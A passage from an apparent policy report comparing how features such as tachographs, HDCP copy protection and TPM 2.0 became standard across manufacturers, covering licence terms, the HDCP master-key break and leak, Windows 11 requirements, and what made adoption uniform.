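Whether cheating pays then depends largely on inspections and fines. Suppose inspectors check 4.7% of working days, the EU average for 2021–2022, recognise half of the false records they see and impose a fine for each. The expected cost of falsifying one day's record is

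0.047 × 0.5 × fine.

The Commission's 2011 survey found fines for the most serious offences ranging from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Germany and Ireland. A €5,000 fine gives an expected cost of about €118 a day, which might deter a haulier. The expected cost in Malta is €1.37 a day, less than almost any haulier could earn from an extra hour of driving. Losing its licence is a heavier penalty for a haulier, but that also depends on an inspector catching the offence.

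Inspection capacity also fell between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs dropped from 20,058 to 17,081, and their stock of equipment for doing so dropped from 13,031 units to 8,336. The smart tachograph's roadside reports could help the remaining officers choose which lorries to stop, if their governments buy enough equipment to receive the reports.

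## How did a private licence bind makers of displays and chips?

Governments imposed the mandates on televisions, telephone switches, phones, cars and lorries. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, came from a private company. No law requires it, but by 2010 it was present wherever people watched commercial high-definition video, including Blu-ray players, set-top boxes and PCs, according to TechPowerUp's *Leaked HDCP Master Key Legit* (2010).

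Intel developed HDCP, and a company called Digital Content Protection licenses it. A maker that signs the licence gets secret keys for its devices. In return, the maker accepts rules on what the devices may do with a film, how well they must resist tampering and who may buy the parts.

### How the check works

Before a player sends a film, it has to check that the screen at the other end of the cable comes from a licensed maker. Neither device can contact the licensor, so the check has to rely on the keys inside them.

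The licensor keeps a secret table of numbers, called a matrix. A toy version is

M = [[2, 3], [3, 5]].

Each device has a public identifier. The licensor multiplies it by M to get the device's private key. If the player's identifier is u = (1, 0) and the screen's is v = (1, 1), their private keys are

Mu = (2×1 + 3×0, 3×1 + 5×0) = (2, 3)

Mv = (2×1 + 3×1, 3×1 + 5×1) = (5, 8).

The devices exchange identifiers openly. Each then combines its own private key with the other's identifier:

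player: 2×1 + 3×1 = 5

screen: 5×1 + 8×0 = 5.

Both get 5, although neither sent that number over the cable. They always agree because M is symmetric, with the same number (3) in the top right and bottom left. If an unlicensed maker gave its screen an invented private key of (4, 4), the screen would get 4 and the check would fail.

The first specification (Digital Content Protection, 2000) used much larger numbers. Each identifier has 40 bits, exactly 20 of them 1s, which allows about 138 billion identifiers. Each private key consists of 40 numbers of 56 bits each. To get the shared secret, a device adds up the 20 numbers in its private key whose positions match the 1s in the other device's identifier, then keeps the last 56 bits of the sum.

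Both devices then mix this secret with a fresh random number from the player, so the encryption key changes with every session. The screen has 100 milliseconds to return a short check value. If it matches the player's own value, and the screen isn't on a signed list of revoked devices, the player sends the encrypted film. It repeats the check about every two seconds.

The real system uses the same arithmetic as the toy version, but its master secret is a table of 40 by 40 numbers, which would fit in about 11 kilobytes. Only someone who has the table can calculate private keys that work together, so every maker has to go to the licensor. But the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explained in *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a 2010 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, that anyone who obtains the table can calculate the private key for any identifier.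 That person could decrypt any link or build unlicensed devices that pass the check.

### Films as the lever

Makers adopted HDCP because their customers wanted to watch films. Every device involved in playing certain content, including the player, the video card and the television, needed valid keys, as Mason (2010), in *Leaked HDCP key is real*, reported. The pressure passed from one contract to the next:

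1. Studios release films in encrypted form, on discs or through streaming services, and insist on protected outputs.
2. A player maker needs keys to decrypt the films. To get them, it signs a licence that requires HDCP on the player's digital outputs.
3. The player sends the full-quality picture only to a screen that passes the HDCP check.
4. A screen maker that wants its customers to see that picture therefore needs HDCP keys too.

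A maker could still legally sell a screen without HDCP, but its owner could watch high-definition content only at degraded quality, according to TechPowerUp. A large television maker that left out HDCP would have saved a few cents per set and lost the buyers who wanted to watch films. The usual problem with hardware mandates is the reverse, in that a maker loses money if it is the only one to add the feature. Microsoft later used its operating system similarly to spread a security chip.

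Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Anti-circumvention law also applies to those that don't, in particular the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which restricts breaking the technical protection on copyrighted works and selling devices designed to break it. The licensor and Warner Bros. later sued LegendSky, a Chinese maker of devices that stripped HDCP from a video signal.

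A private licensor can attach conditions to its own keys without the statutory authority that the FCC needed for the broadcast flag. If a private licence had required the flag, the library groups that defeated it would have had no agency decision to challenge.

### A contract that works like a regulation

The March 2024 version of Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* covers much of what a regulator would put in a technical code.

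| Subject | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of parts | A maker may sell most HDCP components only to other licensees, and must check the buyer's status before delivery | Under version 1, parts meant only for players and other sources may go to anyone |
| Compliance rules | A screen may not copy protected video or send it to an analogue output | The screen may store frames briefly in order to display them |
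| Robustness rules | Users must not be able to defeat the protection with ordinary tools, much as under the broadcast flag rule | Professionals with better equipment may succeed, but only "with difficulty" |
| Rule changes | Makers have 18 months to adopt a new specification and 12 months to adopt new compliance or robustness rules | A change may not stop old and new devices from working together or materially raise the cost |
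| Inspection | The licensor may buy products to examine them, and may ask for a sample and the service manual | Makers don't have to submit to an expert inspection requested by a film owner |
| Revocation | The licensor may revoke keys that someone has copied, published or stolen | The maker can object and take the dispute to arbitration |

Makers test their own products against these rules, as vendors of American truck recorders do. But a recorder vendor could stay in business by registering again under another name, while a maker of HDCP products depends on the licensor for every new batch of keys. A maker that leaves voluntarily has 90 days to sell its stock, but one whose contract the licensor ends because of a breach must stop using HDCP immediately.

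The inspection rules are weaker. A film owner that suspects a product can ask for an independent expert to examine its design, at the film owner's expense. The maker can refuse, and nobody may treat the refusal as evidence against it. The licensor can take apart a television from a shop, but the licence doesn't give it permission to decompile the software. Under these rules, a careful maker could probably hide a weakness for some time.

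The licence also sets damages in advance. A serious breach of confidentiality, such as disclosing keys, costs $1 million. A maker that breaks the compliance or robustness rules owes its profits on the products concerned, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. For breaches of other terms, it owes its profits up to $8 million, with no minimum. A series of related events counts as a single breach.

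These limits weigh more heavily on small firms than on large ones. Suppose a maker earns $20 on each television that breaks the robustness rules. If it sold 10,000 of them, it earned $200,000 and owes five times that, whereas if it sold 10 million, it earned $200 million and owes 4% of it. Damages alone would hardly deter the largest makers, which have more to fear from losing their keys or from a court order to stop selling.

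Film owners can seek such an order themselves. They haven't signed the maker's contract, but it lets those that qualify ask a court to stop the manufacture and sale of products in serious breach. The companies that HDCP is meant to protect therefore don't have to wait for the licensor to act. The losing side pays the winner's reasonable legal fees, up to $1 million.

### Revocation and its limits

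Revoking a key disables a particular screen or repeater (a device that passes the video on). The licensor adds the device's identifier to a list, which film owners distribute with their films. When a player receives the updated list, it stops sending protected films to that device.

The licensor may revoke a key if the same key turns up in more than one device, if somebody has leaked or stolen it, or if a court or another government authority requires it. The licence names the National Security Agency as one such authority. The licensor generally may not revoke a key just because a maker has broken the rules. This limit makes sense, because customers would otherwise lose the use of their televisions over a dispute about the manufacturer's conduct.

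A maker gets at least 15 business days' notice and can contest the revocation before an arbitrator. In an emergency, a court can allow the licensor to revoke the key before the arbitrator decides. If the arbitrator then finds that there were no grounds for revocation, the licensor can restore the key or pay up to $25 per device. But its total liability can't exceed the maker's annual fee, so it would never have to pay the full $25 for more than 600 devices.

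The licence also bars makers from using the keys or identifiers to identify people or gather information about individual devices but, as with the EU's emergency call devices, companies can still collect the same information in other ways.

### What the keys cost

Licensees pay $15,000 a year plus a fee for each order of keys. The cost per device falls steeply with volume, assuming one order a year and one set of keys per device.

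| Key sets ordered | Fee for the order | Cost per device, including annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $1.80 |
| 100,000 | $7,500 | 22.5 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | 3 cents |

The smallest maker in the table pays 60 times as much per device as the largest. Even $1.80 is little compared with the price of a television, but the annual fee alone could be too much for someone who wants to sell a few hundred adapters.

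Keys for screens that use version 2 of HDCP cost the same. Makers of players and other sources instead pay an annual charge, from $500 for up to 100 devices to $20,000 for more than a million.

### Forty keys are enough

In the toy version, someone who extracts the private keys from both devices can reconstruct the master secret. The player's key, (2, 3), is the first column of M. Subtracting it from the screen's key, (5, 8), gives the second column, (3, 5).

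The same method works on the real system. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that an attacker with 40 suitable pairs of public and private keys could recover the master secret in a few seconds. The attacker could then eavesdrop on any link, impersonate any device and create new keys that do not appear on any revocation list. The protocol would not have been secure even if the licensor had signed every device's keys.

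Makers could have changed the design more cheaply in 2001 than later, because fewer devices used it. But CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the five researchers' paper had altered Hollywood's plans. Anti-circumvention law may also have reduced the number of such warnings. Scott Crosby, one of the five, wrote that he didn't expect to analyse any more such schemes while the DMCA remained in its current form.

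In September 2010 somebody posted what appeared to be the HDCP master key online. According to Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out*, a supporter of copy protection insisted that no master key existed, because Hollywood would never have agreed to such a system.

Within days Intel confirmed that the key was real. According to Engadget's *Confirmed*, Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop said the company had derived device keys from the published numbers and found that they worked with its own keys. Intel believed somebody had calculated the key and no insider had leaked it (Mastis (2010), in *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*). That would fit the attack published nine years earlier.

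Revocation could not stop this, because a pirate could choose a new identifier whenever the licensor blocked the old one, or copy the identifier of an innocent customer's television. The licensor also could not withdraw the whole system without cutting off films to everyone who owned an HDCP device.

Intel was still not very worried, because anyone using the key would have to build it into a chip (iClarified). In *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, Schneier (2010) quoted a similar assessment that home users with software were less of a danger than "shady hardware makers" selling black-market cards. Several of his readers replied that programmable chips, which hobbyists could buy, would be enough. Others pointed out that software could decrypt a recording slowly after the film had finished.

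Intel was probably right about the amount of piracy, but less because of the chips than because pirates could already copy the compressed film from the disc, as Schneier's readers noted. Few of them had a reason to capture the video from the cable, where it is uncompressed. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 24 frames a second, uncompressed video comes to about 150 megabytes a second, or just over a terabyte for a two-hour film, which is more than 20 times what a double-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

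### Version 2 replaces the arithmetic

HDCP 2 gives each screen its own private key for RSA, a standard encryption method, and a certificate signed by the licensor. The player and the screen then agree on a random 128-bit secret. An attacker who steals the private keys of 40 screens can no longer use them to make a valid key for another screen. The licensor's signing key is still a central secret, but an attacker shouldn't be able to calculate it from the keys in devices on sale.

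All licensed devices also share a secret number called the global constant, the only long-term secret that the licence lists for a player. Revoking a leaked screen key affects only that screen, but a leak of the global constant can't be traced to a single device.

The Digital Content Protection licence has stricter rules for version 2. The most sensitive functions must rely on security built into the hardware, and they must withstand professional software tools as well as ordinary ones. A company that sells chips with keys inside must keep a record of who bought each one for three years. If a key turns up in an illegal device, the licensor can find out which company bought the chip.

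Such tracing is useful because an attacker doesn't need the master key if he can get a licensed chip that decrypts the video and sends it on unencrypted. Schneier's readers disagreed about how common such devices were in 2010. One said he owned a $25 switch that removed HDCP, while another doubted that cheap ones were sold in Asia.

Outside experts were slow to examine version 2 of the protocol. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Reposted* (August 2012) said its author could find no serious review and expected to find bugs in the design.

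### Security system or market control?

Felten concluded in 2010 that HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". He expected mainstream makers to keep taking licences even though the master key was public.

In July 2026, almost 16 years after the leak, the licensor still offered licences and keys for version 1, according to Digital Content Protection's *Licensing*. Anyone with the published table can calculate these keys for free, so makers that buy them are paying for permission to use them. Some of the demand may come from the need for new televisions to work with old players, in which case buyers' old equipment keeps makers tied to the licence.

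The studios' behaviour also supports Felten. They relied on HDCP for years after researchers had shown how to break it, and used it to protect films that pirates could copy from discs. This would have been a poor use of effort if their only aim had been to keep films off the internet, because pirates need only one good copy from any source.

Version 2 is harder to reconcile with his view, because it made designs more complicated and the licence demands far better protection of the keys. A licensor that cared only about controlling respectable manufacturers could have kept the broken system and relied on the law, since Samsung or Sony would be unlikely to risk a lawsuit to save three cents per television.

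But strong encryption also strengthens control over the market. Before the leak, a maker without a licence couldn't build a working screen for protected films. Afterwards it could, and only patents, copyright law and the threat of a lawsuit could stop it. These legal barriers work well against a company with a brand and American distributors, but less well against a small factory that sells adapters online. With version 2, makers once again needed the licensor's keys to build a working screen.

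Controlling the market also gave films some protection, which is easy to miss in Felten's contrast between the two. The licence forbids screens and repeaters from recording protected video, so an established electronics company couldn't sell a recorder that customers plugged in between a Blu-ray player and a television. Most people who might have copied a film that way would not have built their own equipment, even after 2010. The number of copies this prevented is unknown, and it may be small because downloading a pirated film was easier.

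HDCP also caused problems for viewers who never intended to copy anything. Felten thought its main practical effect had been to create one more way for a player and a television to fail to work together. Some people had good monitors without HDCP keys and had to replace them or accept a worse picture.

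## How did Microsoft make TPM 2.0 standard in PCs?

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, became standard in PCs because Microsoft required it. The requirement applied first to new models that PC makers wanted certified for Windows, and five years later to PCs whose owners wanted Windows 11. HDCP spread because manufacturers needed secret keys that only its licensor could supply, whereas the TPM has a published specification and many companies make it.

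### What a TPM does

A TPM stores keys and records what software a computer started. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* explains that a TPM only receives commands and returns responses, so it can't stop a program from running.

The TPM releases a sealed key only if the computer has started with the expected software. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can seal its key this way. If a thief starts a stolen laptop with an altered system, the TPM withholds the key and the files stay unreadable. Moving the disk to another computer doesn't help, because only the original computer's TPM can release the key.

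The record itself comes from a measured start-up. Each piece of start-up software computes a fingerprint of the next piece and sends it to the TPM before that piece runs. The TPM combines the fingerprint with a number it already holds. A toy version of the rule is

new number = remainder of (3 × old number + fingerprint) ÷ 101.

Suppose the TPM's number starts at 0, and each step triples it and adds the next fingerprint. If the firmware, the boot loader and the core of Windows have the fingerprints 7, 4 and 9, the number goes to 7, then 25, then 84. If malware changes the boot loader's fingerprint to 5, the number ends at 87. Real TPMs instead use a hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find altered software that leads to the expected number.

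Remote attestation, which several proposals would reuse on AI chips, is a signed report of that record. For example, a company's server might send an employee's laptop a random number, so that the laptop can't reuse an old report. The TPM signs the number and the record with a key that never leaves the TPM. The server gives the laptop access to the company's files only if the record matches approved software. But the report covers only what the machine started, so it looks the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved software.

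### Separate chips and firmware

TPMs were traditionally separate chips on the motherboard. A PC maker can have such a chip certified on its own, but the chip is an extra part to buy and is awkward to fit in small devices. TPM 2.0 can also run as firmware in a protected mode of the main processor. Intel includes a firmware version in its Core processors from the eighth generation onwards and says it needs no dedicated processing or memory. A PC maker that buys these processors anyway can add a TPM at almost no cost.

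Microsoft accepts both separate TPM chips and TPMs built into the processor. Digital Trends' *Why Microsoft won't budge on Windows 11 TPM requirement* objected that this undermines the case for a strict rule, because processors have had serious security flaws, such as Spectre and Meltdown. But most separate chips communicate with the rest of the computer over a connection on the motherboard, according to the Department of Defense's *TPM Use Cases*, and someone with physical access may be able to read the signals. Requiring separate chips would have cost much more without being safer in every respect.

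### From open standard to certification rule

The specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, a non-profit with more than 100 members. They include AMD, Intel, Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, so some of the companies that would have to supply TPMs helped design them. An earlier version became an international standard in 2009. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) announced that version 2.0 had become one too, and listed China, Russia and the United States among the countries that had voted for it.

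A standard doesn't oblige anyone to use it, but government purchasing gave PC makers one reason to include a TPM. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* notes that government customers may buy only computers with certified TPM parts, which can force makers to use those parts in all their business PCs. But a purchasing rule covers only what that customer buys, so a maker could still leave the TPM out of a cheap laptop for home users.

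Microsoft first planned to require TPM 2.0 with Windows 8.1, but made it optional after hardware vendors objected, according to TechRadar's *Hardware vendors can avoid TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 if needed*. It tried again with Windows 10, requiring devices to have TPM 2.0, as a chip or in firmware, from 28 July 2016. Microsoft said it would enforce this through its hardware certification programme (TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*).

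The announcement referred to all Windows 10 devices, but Microsoft's later guidance limits the rule to new models and existing models that get a major hardware update. The EU made a similar concession to carmakers when it introduced eCall. In May 2016, Cherry advised organisations that wanted the security features to make sure the devices they bought supported TPM 2.0 (*Windows 10 Devices Require TPM 2.0*).

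### Why PC makers complied

Microsoft controlled both the certificate and the Windows licence that a PC maker buys for each machine. A maker that ignored the rule would have risked losing the operating system most of its customers wanted. In December 2025, 94% of the computers in a survey by the games platform Steam still ran Windows (Windows Latest's *Windows 10's extended support ends in eight month* (2026)). Refusing would also have saved very little money once processors came with a TPM.

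Microsoft's retreat over Windows 8.1 shows that PC makers had some power when enough of them objected. Microsoft needs new PCs to sell Windows on, so it could not easily have refused to certify most of the industry. By 2016 TPM 2.0 was more widely available, so makers presumably had less reason to object.

Microsoft had used the same method before. Since June 2013, it had required manufacturers to ship PCs with Secure Boot switched on, so that the PCs would start only software signed by an approved company. Like the HDCP licensor, Microsoft didn't need a law to impose either rule.

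### The same rule reaches owners

Windows 11, released in October 2021, will officially install only on a PC with TPM 2.0. By then, makers had been including it in new models for five years. TechRepublic's *Windows 11* (2021) describes four to five years as a typical replacement cycle for business PCs. If owners replaced a fifth of all PCs each year and every new one had TPM 2.0, the coverage formula gives

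1 − (4/5)^5 = 67%

after five years, and 89% after ten. The true share in 2021 was probably lower, because the 2016 rule exempted existing models and home users may keep their PCs longer.

Many owners had a TPM without knowing it. TechRepublic inferred from the reaction to Windows 11 that many TPMs had never been switched on, although the 2016 rule required makers to enable them by default. The new rule gave owners a reason to check, because they needed the TPM switched on to upgrade.

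The TPM requirement by itself blocks fewer Windows 11 upgrades than people tend to think. Windows 11 also accepts only certain processors, generally Intel's eighth generation or AMD's Zen 2 and later. According to Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021), all of these have a built-in TPM. A PC with a supported processor therefore nearly always meets the TPM requirement, unless someone has disabled the TPM. But a PC from 2017 with a working TPM 2.0 may still fail because of its processor.

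After complaints, Microsoft tested Intel's seventh-generation and AMD's first Zen processors. In August 2021 it added a few Intel processors, and none from AMD, to Windows 11's list of supported processors.

| Date | Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | TPM 2.0 becomes an international standard | Nobody |
| 28 July 2016 | Certification requires TPM 2.0 | Makers of new Windows 10 models |
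| October 2021 | Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0 | Owners who want the new system |
| 14 October 2025 | Regular Windows 10 support ends | Owners still using Windows 10 |

### Microsoft's security case

Microsoft argued that software alone can't stop some attacks. Malware that runs before Windows can undermine every security program that starts after it. Attackers can also steal passwords remotely. Windows Hello, the Windows login system, instead keeps its secret in the TPM and unlocks it with a PIN, a face or a fingerprint. BitLocker protects data on lost laptops, and Microsoft cited Forrester research that found lost or stolen devices played a part in 20% of reported breaches.

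These are sensible reasons for having a TPM, but Microsoft's figures don't show how much the TPM alone contributes. The company's best-known claim, a 60% reduction in malware on tested devices, is for a combination of Windows Hello, device encryption, Secure Boot and two features that isolate parts of Windows from the rest.

Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements and the PC Health Check* (2021) also reported 67% fewer compromises at organisations that had replaced older login methods with safer ones. But organisations can add a second login step without a TPM, and those that do may be more careful in other ways.

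The same post said that PCs below the minimum requirements had 52% more crashes in the core of Windows, while PCs that met them were 99.8% crash-free. If both figures use the same measure, PCs below the requirements were still about 99.7% crash-free. Microsoft attributed the difference largely to drivers, the software that runs a computer's components, so the difference is weak evidence about TPMs. In later marketing material, Microsoft claimed a "reported 62% drop in security incidents", again for a whole set of Windows 11 features.

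A better argument is that if every PC has the necessary hardware, Microsoft can turn protections on by default for everyone, including people who would never look for them in a menu. David Weston, who led operating system security at Microsoft, told TechRepublic that he wanted to turn on existing protections instead of inventing new ones. Few PCs had shipped with them on, because of worries about compatibility and performance. But the added security has to justify the cost of replacing PCs that lack the hardware.

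### How many PCs were left behind?

When Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, PCs that could not run Windows 11 kept working but stopped receiving free security fixes unless their owners joined an extension programme. Estimates of the number of these PCs vary widely.

The highest estimate comes from Dell. Sims reports in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* that, according to figures from a Dell earnings call, around a billion PCs ran Windows 10 at the end of 2025 and hundreds of millions of them could not meet the requirements. The total looks high because StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, put Windows 10's share of Windows PCs at around 45% in late 2025. A billion Windows 10 PCs would then mean about 2.2 billion Windows PCs, while Microsoft spoke in 2021 of "more than 1 billion" Windows users. Dell also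 sells replacement PCs, so it could benefit from a high estimate.

Lansweeper, a company that tracks business hardware, found far fewer. In July 2026 it reported that 16.9% of Windows devices ran Windows 10 and that only 2.8% of those failed Windows 11's hardware requirements (Help Net Security, *The Windows 10 hangover is becoming a security problem*, 2026). Dell's "hundreds of millions" would be at least 20% of its billion. The figures probably differ partly because businesses replace PCs sooner than households do, and had had more time to do so by July 2026.

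Other estimates count everyone still using Windows 10, including people who could upgrade but haven't. HP's finance chief estimated in May 2026 that they made up roughly 30% of the installed base, according to Windows Latest's *HP admits 30% of PCs still run Windows 10, rejecting Windows 11* (2026). In January 2026, the security firm ESET counted 21 million PCs running Windows 10 in German households, or 48% of the total. In Lansweeper's data, healthcare and pharmaceuticals had the highest share of Windows 10 devices. Many of these devices are tied to specialised equipment whose vendors have to certify any change.

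Microsoft relaxed the deadline in stages. Consumers could get another year of security updates by paying $30, redeeming 1,000 points from its rewards scheme, or backing up their settings to a Microsoft account. After the consumer group Euroconsumers objected, users in the European Economic Area got the updates free without having to back up their settings. In 2026 Microsoft extended the consumer updates to 12 October 2027 without a formal announcement.

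Businesses pay $61 per PC for the first year, and the price doubles in each of the next two, for a total of $427 over three years (TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*). According to ServerNews' *ESU на носу*, Lansweeper believes the remaining machines are mainly those where paying is cheaper or easier than replacing the equipment they are attached to.

The end of Windows 10 support moved many people to Windows 11. StatCounter put Windows 11 at 52.9% of Windows PCs in September 2025 and 71.5% a year later, when Windows 10 was at 27.77% (CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026)). All of the net growth came in the first five months, since Windows 11 had already reached 72.57% by February.

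These shares only approximate TPM coverage, because many PCs that still run Windows 10 have a TPM and some people have installed Windows 11 on hardware that doesn't qualify. Jacobs warns in *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades* that Microsoft may deny updates to such installations.

### China and other exceptions

China had restricted foreign encryption products since 1999. These products needed a certificate from a state office, and in practice only Chinese-owned companies could get one, according to ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) lists TPM chips among the products covered, but says the restrictions did not affect firmware.

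TPM 2.0 made a compromise easier because it supports several sets of algorithms, including three developed in China, whereas the previous version allowed only one. A chip can therefore follow the international standard and still use Chinese cryptography. *INFO* (kurtsh, 2019), a blog post relaying answers from Microsoft staff, says that China approved TPM 2.0 in 2015 and that Microsoft's Surface computers sold there contained a chip from the Chinese company Nationz. Microsoft also delayed its TPM 2.0 requirement for new PCs in China until 2018.

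Even so, many Chinese users could not install Windows 11 when it came out, Ye reported in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*. One complained that Dell had left the TPM out of laptops sold in China to comply with government policy. Ye described foreign TPM chips as banned, which seems to conflict with the approval of TPM 2.0. Perhaps China had accepted the standard but not every foreign chip that follows it.

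A Chinese encryption law that took effect in January 2020 eased restrictions on foreign firms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), but laptops already sold without a TPM still lacked one. China also has its own standard for a similar component, the trusted cryptography module.

According to an analyst at Counterpoint Research, Microsoft let some systems in China and Russia run Windows 11 without a TPM, but ordinary consumers could not get this exemption (Tom's Guide's *China unable to update to Windows 11*). PC makers elsewhere can ask Microsoft to approve special-purpose commercial systems and custom orders without an active TPM. A 2024 edition of Windows 11 for cash machines, shop tills and similar devices makes the TPM optional (Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 LTSC 2024 arrives making TPM and Secure Boot optional*).

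### Who benefits and who decides

Microsoft had a commercial interest in a rule that made older PCs obsolete, because PC makers buy a Windows licence for each new machine. But it supported Windows 10 for four years after Windows 11 came out, and Weston said most of the businesses it consulted expected no difficulty with the requirements. The rush to upgrade was also temporary. Sales of Windows licences to PC makers fell 27% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, when businesses were buying new machines before support for Windows 10 ended.

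Competition among TPM suppliers is less of a worry, because anyone can build to the open standard and Windows treats all compatible TPMs alike. But Microsoft now designs its own security processor, Pluton, which can serve as the TPM (Hosking, 2024), so it has a stake in a component that it requires others to include.

Other critics say owners are losing control of their machines. Jacobs describes Windows 11 as tying the hardware more closely to Microsoft's operating system and online services. Faulty updates have also triggered BitLocker's recovery screen on some PCs, forcing owners to find a key they may not have known they needed. When the hardware requirements first drew complaints in 2021, Weston said that Microsoft was "open enough to allow people to really do what they want to do". Owners can install another system, such as Linux, and France plans to move 2.5 million government workstations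 to it. Switching is realistic for a government or an enthusiast, but less so for someone whose work depends on Windows programs.

The TPM only responds to commands, so it doesn't take control away from an owner by itself. Its effect on the owner depends on who requests its reports and how they use them. An employer can check its own laptops to protect its property, but Microsoft now plans to check machines that belong to its customers. Many organisations run a server that activates their copies of Windows, and from the next long-term release of Windows Server, that server will have to prove its state through TPM attestation. A server that fails will no longer be able to activate anything, Notebookcheck reports.

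## What made adoption uniform across manufacturers?

In nearly all the precedents, every maker selling in the market ended up fitting the feature. The table compares how that happened. It has ten rows for nine precedents because the EU and the United States regulated recorders in lorries differently.

| Feature | Who set the condition, and where it applied | Who had to comply | Imports | Older units | Fitted, used and effective? |
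|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television tuners | Congress and the FCC, at shipment and import | Anyone shipping or importing sets for sale | Covered | No duty | Fitted; UHF little used while reception was poor; effective only slowly |
| V-chip | Congress and the FCC, at shipment and import | Anyone shipping or importing sets for sale | Covered | No duty | Fitted; 16% of parents had used it by 2006; little effect on what children watched |
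| Broadcast flag | FCC, at sale | Makers of receivers and demodulators | Covered | No duty | Never took effect |
| Wiretap functions | Congress, while the network operates | Telephone carriers; suppliers had to offer the feature | Covered through carriers' purchases | Exempt until the government paid or the carrier upgraded | Fitted in new switches; inactive in many old ones; useful mainly on mobile networks |
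| Phone location | FCC, while the carrier provides service | Carriers | Covered through carriers' purchases | 95% of subscribers had to have a capable phone | Fitted; used automatically in 911 calls; weaker indoors |
| eCall | EU, at type approval | Carmakers | Covered | Older models exempt, including new cars of those models | Fitted in new models; on by default; lives saved unknown |
| EU tachograph | EU, at approval of the device and use of the vehicle | Device makers, workshops and hauliers | Covered | Replacement in cross-border vehicles | Fitted; used under inspection; manipulation continues |
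| US truck recorder | Congress and the trucking regulator, on the road | Truck operators; vendors certified their own devices | Covered through operators' purchases | Retrofit, except for engines from before 2000 | Fitted; fewer hours violations; no proven fall in crashes |
| HDCP | Private licensor, when supplying keys | Makers that sign the licence | Covered | Screens without it showed a worse picture | Fitted; used automatically; effect on piracy unknown |
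| TPM 2.0 | Microsoft, at certification and later at installation | PC makers, then owners | Covered, with exceptions in China and Russia | No official upgrade to Windows 11 | Fitted in new PCs; Windows uses it for login and encryption; separate effect unmeasured |

A binding condition is the best-supported explanation for uniform adoption. Emergency call systems, digital tuners and TPM 2.0 were all optional at first, and became standard only once makers had to include them to get something they needed. The makers and the technology were much the same before and after the change. The table offers little other comparison, since the broadcast flag is its only outright failure. These cases also leave open what kind of condition works and what else has to be in place.

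### Six explanations

The most obvious explanation for uniform adoption seems to be a condition of sale that no manufacturer can avoid. A carmaker, for example, can't sell a car without type approval. HDCP copy protection is the strongest evidence against this explanation. A manufacturer could lawfully sell a screen without it, but would have lost customers who wanted to watch films.

Suppose a maker earns a profit m on each unit, the feature costs f per unit, and a share q of buyers would go elsewhere if the maker left it out. The maker should fit the feature if

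f < q × m.

If HDCP keys cost 3 cents a set and the maker's profit is $20 a set, including HDCP is worthwhile when leaving it out would lose the maker more than 0.15% of its buyers. A legal ban on selling sets without a feature raises that loss to 100%, but a cheap feature doesn't need such a strong incentive.

Equal treatment of imports matters because foreign makers could otherwise undercut domestic ones. A rule that binds sellers has to address imports explicitly, as the television laws did. The US wiretap law had no import ban, but it still affected foreign makers because it bound the carriers that bought their switches, and a rule that binds buyers covers foreign and domestic products alike.

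Low cost helped HDCP and the TPM spread, but digital tuners spread despite being expensive at first, because the mandate kept any maker from undercutting the others by leaving them out. A mandate can also lower a feature's cost, as the European Commission expected with eCall. Cost therefore matters most when a private company wants to impose a feature, because the company has only its own product or content to bargain with.

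A common standard was ready before Microsoft required TPM 2.0, while the lack of one delayed the wiretap functions for years. But GPS spread through American phones under a rule that let carriers choose between two different ways of finding a caller. A standard is essential when products from different makers have to work together, as a player and a screen do, though an accuracy target may be enough when each product can do the job alone.

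Lead time better explains when makers complied than whether they did. Carriers originally had four years to add wiretap functions but missed the deadline because the industry standard came so late. The lead time that matters starts when makers know what to build and ends when they have to sell it. Long lead times also slow adoption, as when the EU's exemption for existing car models greatly slowed the spread of eCall.

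Finally, a customer or platform owner may demand the feature. Film studios demanded HDCP, Microsoft demanded the TPM, and telephone carriers demanded wiretap software. Such demand isn't always necessary, since every television maker fitted the V-chip even though hardly anyone asked for it.

Customer demand is a better guide to what happens after a feature is fitted than to whether every manufacturer fits it. Microsoft built Windows functions around the TPM, and people who call 911 want emergency services to be able to locate them. Customers gave television makers no such reason to make the V-chip easy to find or to improve a UHF tuner beyond the legal minimum, and truckers had a reason to defeat their recorders. A regulator can get an unwanted feature into every product, but it then has to test and inspect the feature itself, because customers won't enforce its quality by complaining or buying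 elsewhere.

### Equipment authorisation in the United States

A government can use an existing approval procedure to impose a binding condition. Most electronic devices already need FCC authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. Under the stricter procedure, certification, a laboratory tests the device and a private certification body reviews the results. Makers of many other devices may declare compliance themselves.

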